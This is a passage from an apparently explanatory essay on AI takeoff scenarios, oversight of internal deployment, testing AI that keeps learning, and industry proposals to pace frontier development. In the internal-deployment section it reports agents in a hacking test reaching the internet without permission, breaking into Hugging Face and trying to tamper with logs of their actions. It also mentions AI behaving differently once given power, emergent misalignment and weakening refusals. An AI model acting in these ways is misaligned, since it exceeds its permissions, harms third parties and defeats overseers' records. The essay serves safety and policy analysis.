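People and organisations with useful data would also have more power over AI companies. Reed says Ukraine is already using this power, and he thinks it could matter especially for Europe, which has little chance of building superintelligence itself but has a lot of scientific and industrial data. A national health service could, for example, share its records only with developers that accepted independent safety tests. It would have less bargaining power if other health services offered similar data without conditions. Such competition is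 one reason firms may not withhold data for long.

A gradual takeoff would not reveal every problem, because an AI might behave well in minor jobs and badly once it had real power. Businesses would also have years to become dependent on AI, which would make the technology harder to withdraw. Since rivals tend to copy each other's advances within months, any agreement to slow down would have to include many companies.

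### Whether to watch AI inside the laboratories

Policymakers are paying more attention to internal deployment, in which an AI company uses models it has not released. Companies' safety policies have changed in a similar way. Reed says they used to focus on AI that could copy itself and survive on its own, but in 2024 and 2025 they began to focus on AI that could do AI research.

Reed thinks the attention to internal deployment "may well be misplaced". If a laboratory can't produce a general superintelligence in private, policymakers would learn more from watching which industries AI companies enter and whose data they obtain.

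Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Forethought, come close to the opposite conclusion. Companies use their newest AI internally first, so they could automate most of their research without outsiders knowing. Current reporting rules either don't cover this use properly or don't specify what companies should report. As people did less of the research, they could also lose the skills to notice when something is wrong. Badly aligned AI could also pass its faults on to the systems it helped build.

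Public tests give outsiders some warning. Clark cites PostTrainBench, in which AI agents try to improve small language models by training them further. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by researchers at AI companies. But the test measures only what AI can do on a standard task, and a company could be using AI for much more of its work than outsiders realise.

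An AI also doesn't need to be superintelligent in every field to do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on hacking tasks that they were meant to work on separately. Chan and colleagues report that agents set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They could do this without being released or learning a new occupation. Governments therefore have good reason to watch internal deployment even if Reed is right about general superintelligence.

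Reed's view offers some reassurance about what would happen next. Chan and colleagues agree that AI might become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it did in others, which would give society more time to respond. However, some defences take a lot of physical work. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines and give them to each patient.

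### Testing a system that keeps learning

Safety tests before release are most useful if customers keep using the system the developer tested. This is roughly what happens with a model whose weights are fixed, although people can still give it new instructions and tools. A model that kept learning would change after the test. Byrnes notes that such an AI might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. A low score on a dangerous skill would therefore be weak evidence of what the AI could do after a few months of use.

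Its behaviour could change as well as its abilities. Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. OpenAI researchers found later that year that a small amount of further training on good examples could largely reverse the effect. Behaviour can also change without any change to the weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that AI agents could become less likely to refuse harmful requests as they built up memories of earlier tasks.

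Forgetting could cause similar problems. In 2026, Wang and colleagues trained a model on several subjects in turn, and it lost most of its earlier skill with software tools. Safe behaviour also comes partly from training, so later training might weaken it too. None of these experiments shows how much a commercial system would change over months of ordinary work, but together they are good evidence that a developer can't rely on a single test before release.

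Copies that learned from different customers would gradually become different systems. Suppose a company had 100,000 such copies and tested 300 of them at random. If 1% had developed a serious fault, the company would have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty copy. If only 1 in 10,000 had the fault, the chance would be 3%, even though ten copies would be faulty. Automatic tests might be able to check every copy after every update, but people could not review all the results.

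Patel's idea of merging what the copies learn into a central model would make testing easier, because the company could test one new version before sending it to everyone. A fault the company missed could then spread to every copy at once. Keeping the copies separate would limit the spread but leave the company with far more systems to check.

Small errors could also build up over many rounds of training. Clark gives the example of an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate each time one generation of AI trains the next. After 50 generations the accuracy would be about 95%, and after 500 about 61%. Those 500 generations would take 125 years with three-month training runs, but less than a year and a half with nightly updates. This is a reason to check frequently updated models often, although the calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way, and an overnight update would probably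 change a model much less than a full training run.

Tests of an AI that keeps learning after release can go out of date whether takeoff is fast or slow. In a fast takeoff, the AI might learn so much in a day that last week's test no longer applies. In a slow one, it might change so gradually over several years that nobody notices. Developers could respond by repeating tests after release, limiting how much a copy may change between tests, and keeping earlier versions to go back to. Keeping earlier versions helps only if developers discover the fault while they can still switch the AI off.

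### Proposals to pace AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for preparations and doesn't call for an immediate slowdown.

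In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), saying that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan, under which training would continue throughout. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

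Chan and colleagues suggest further measures for governments, including closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research and ways to pause particular work there. Some of these measures depend much more than others on operations being large and visible.

| Proposal | If takeoff needs large data centres | If training is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of data centres (Chan and colleagues) | Could reveal and pause automated research | Would miss most developers |
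| Limits on advanced chips for China (Amodei) | Could preserve a lead | Would do little, since a few chips would be enough |
| Agreed limits on the rate of progress (Amodei) | Could work among a few companies | Would leave out developers nobody knew about |
| Evaluators inside companies (Amodei) | Could see research before release | Would still work, but only in companies that had them |
| Standard reports on automated research (Chan and colleagues) | Could show that research was speeding up | Would still work for known developers |
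| Tests on computers cut off from the internet (Chan and colleagues) | Would make escape harder | Would still work for any developer that chose to do them |
| Safety research done in advance (Byrnes) | Useful | Useful, and perhaps the main protection |

Evaluators inside companies may be the most useful of the measures that don't depend on large training runs. They could notice a small research project with surprising results, which someone monitoring data centres would probably miss. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic would adopt this measure on its own and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Evaluators would not help if a company or university without them made the discovery.

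Outlook India also reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Governments can already influence releases. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. In a gradual takeoff, withholding AI from the public would slow progress, because AI would lose the experience it needed. In Forethought's two-stage takeoff, it would delay AI's spread through the economy but not the research inside the laboratory. In Byrnes's takeoff, it would have almost no effect, because he doesn't expect a release before superintelligence.

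Amodei thinks delaying critical levels of AI ability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. In a two-stage takeoff, the delay could double the time people have to supervise the research, and the companies that would have to agree to it are mostly known. In a sudden takeoff, the delay could be longer than the whole takeoff, but an agreement among today's leading companies might not affect the group that made the discovery.

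In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says Amodei means his five proposed elements for legislation as a minimum. Zvi doubts that careful operation and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence, and he thinks Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself. Anthropic's hope of setting an example would also be less realistic if tens of thousands of organisations could build superintelligence, because the least careful of them could cause a disaster however well the others behaved.

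Slowing down also has risks and legal obstacles. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse badly designed rules to hold back every company except one it favoured. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Byrnes expects little from regulation, but thinks it would help slightly if governments announced that AI companies could work together on safety without breaking competition law.
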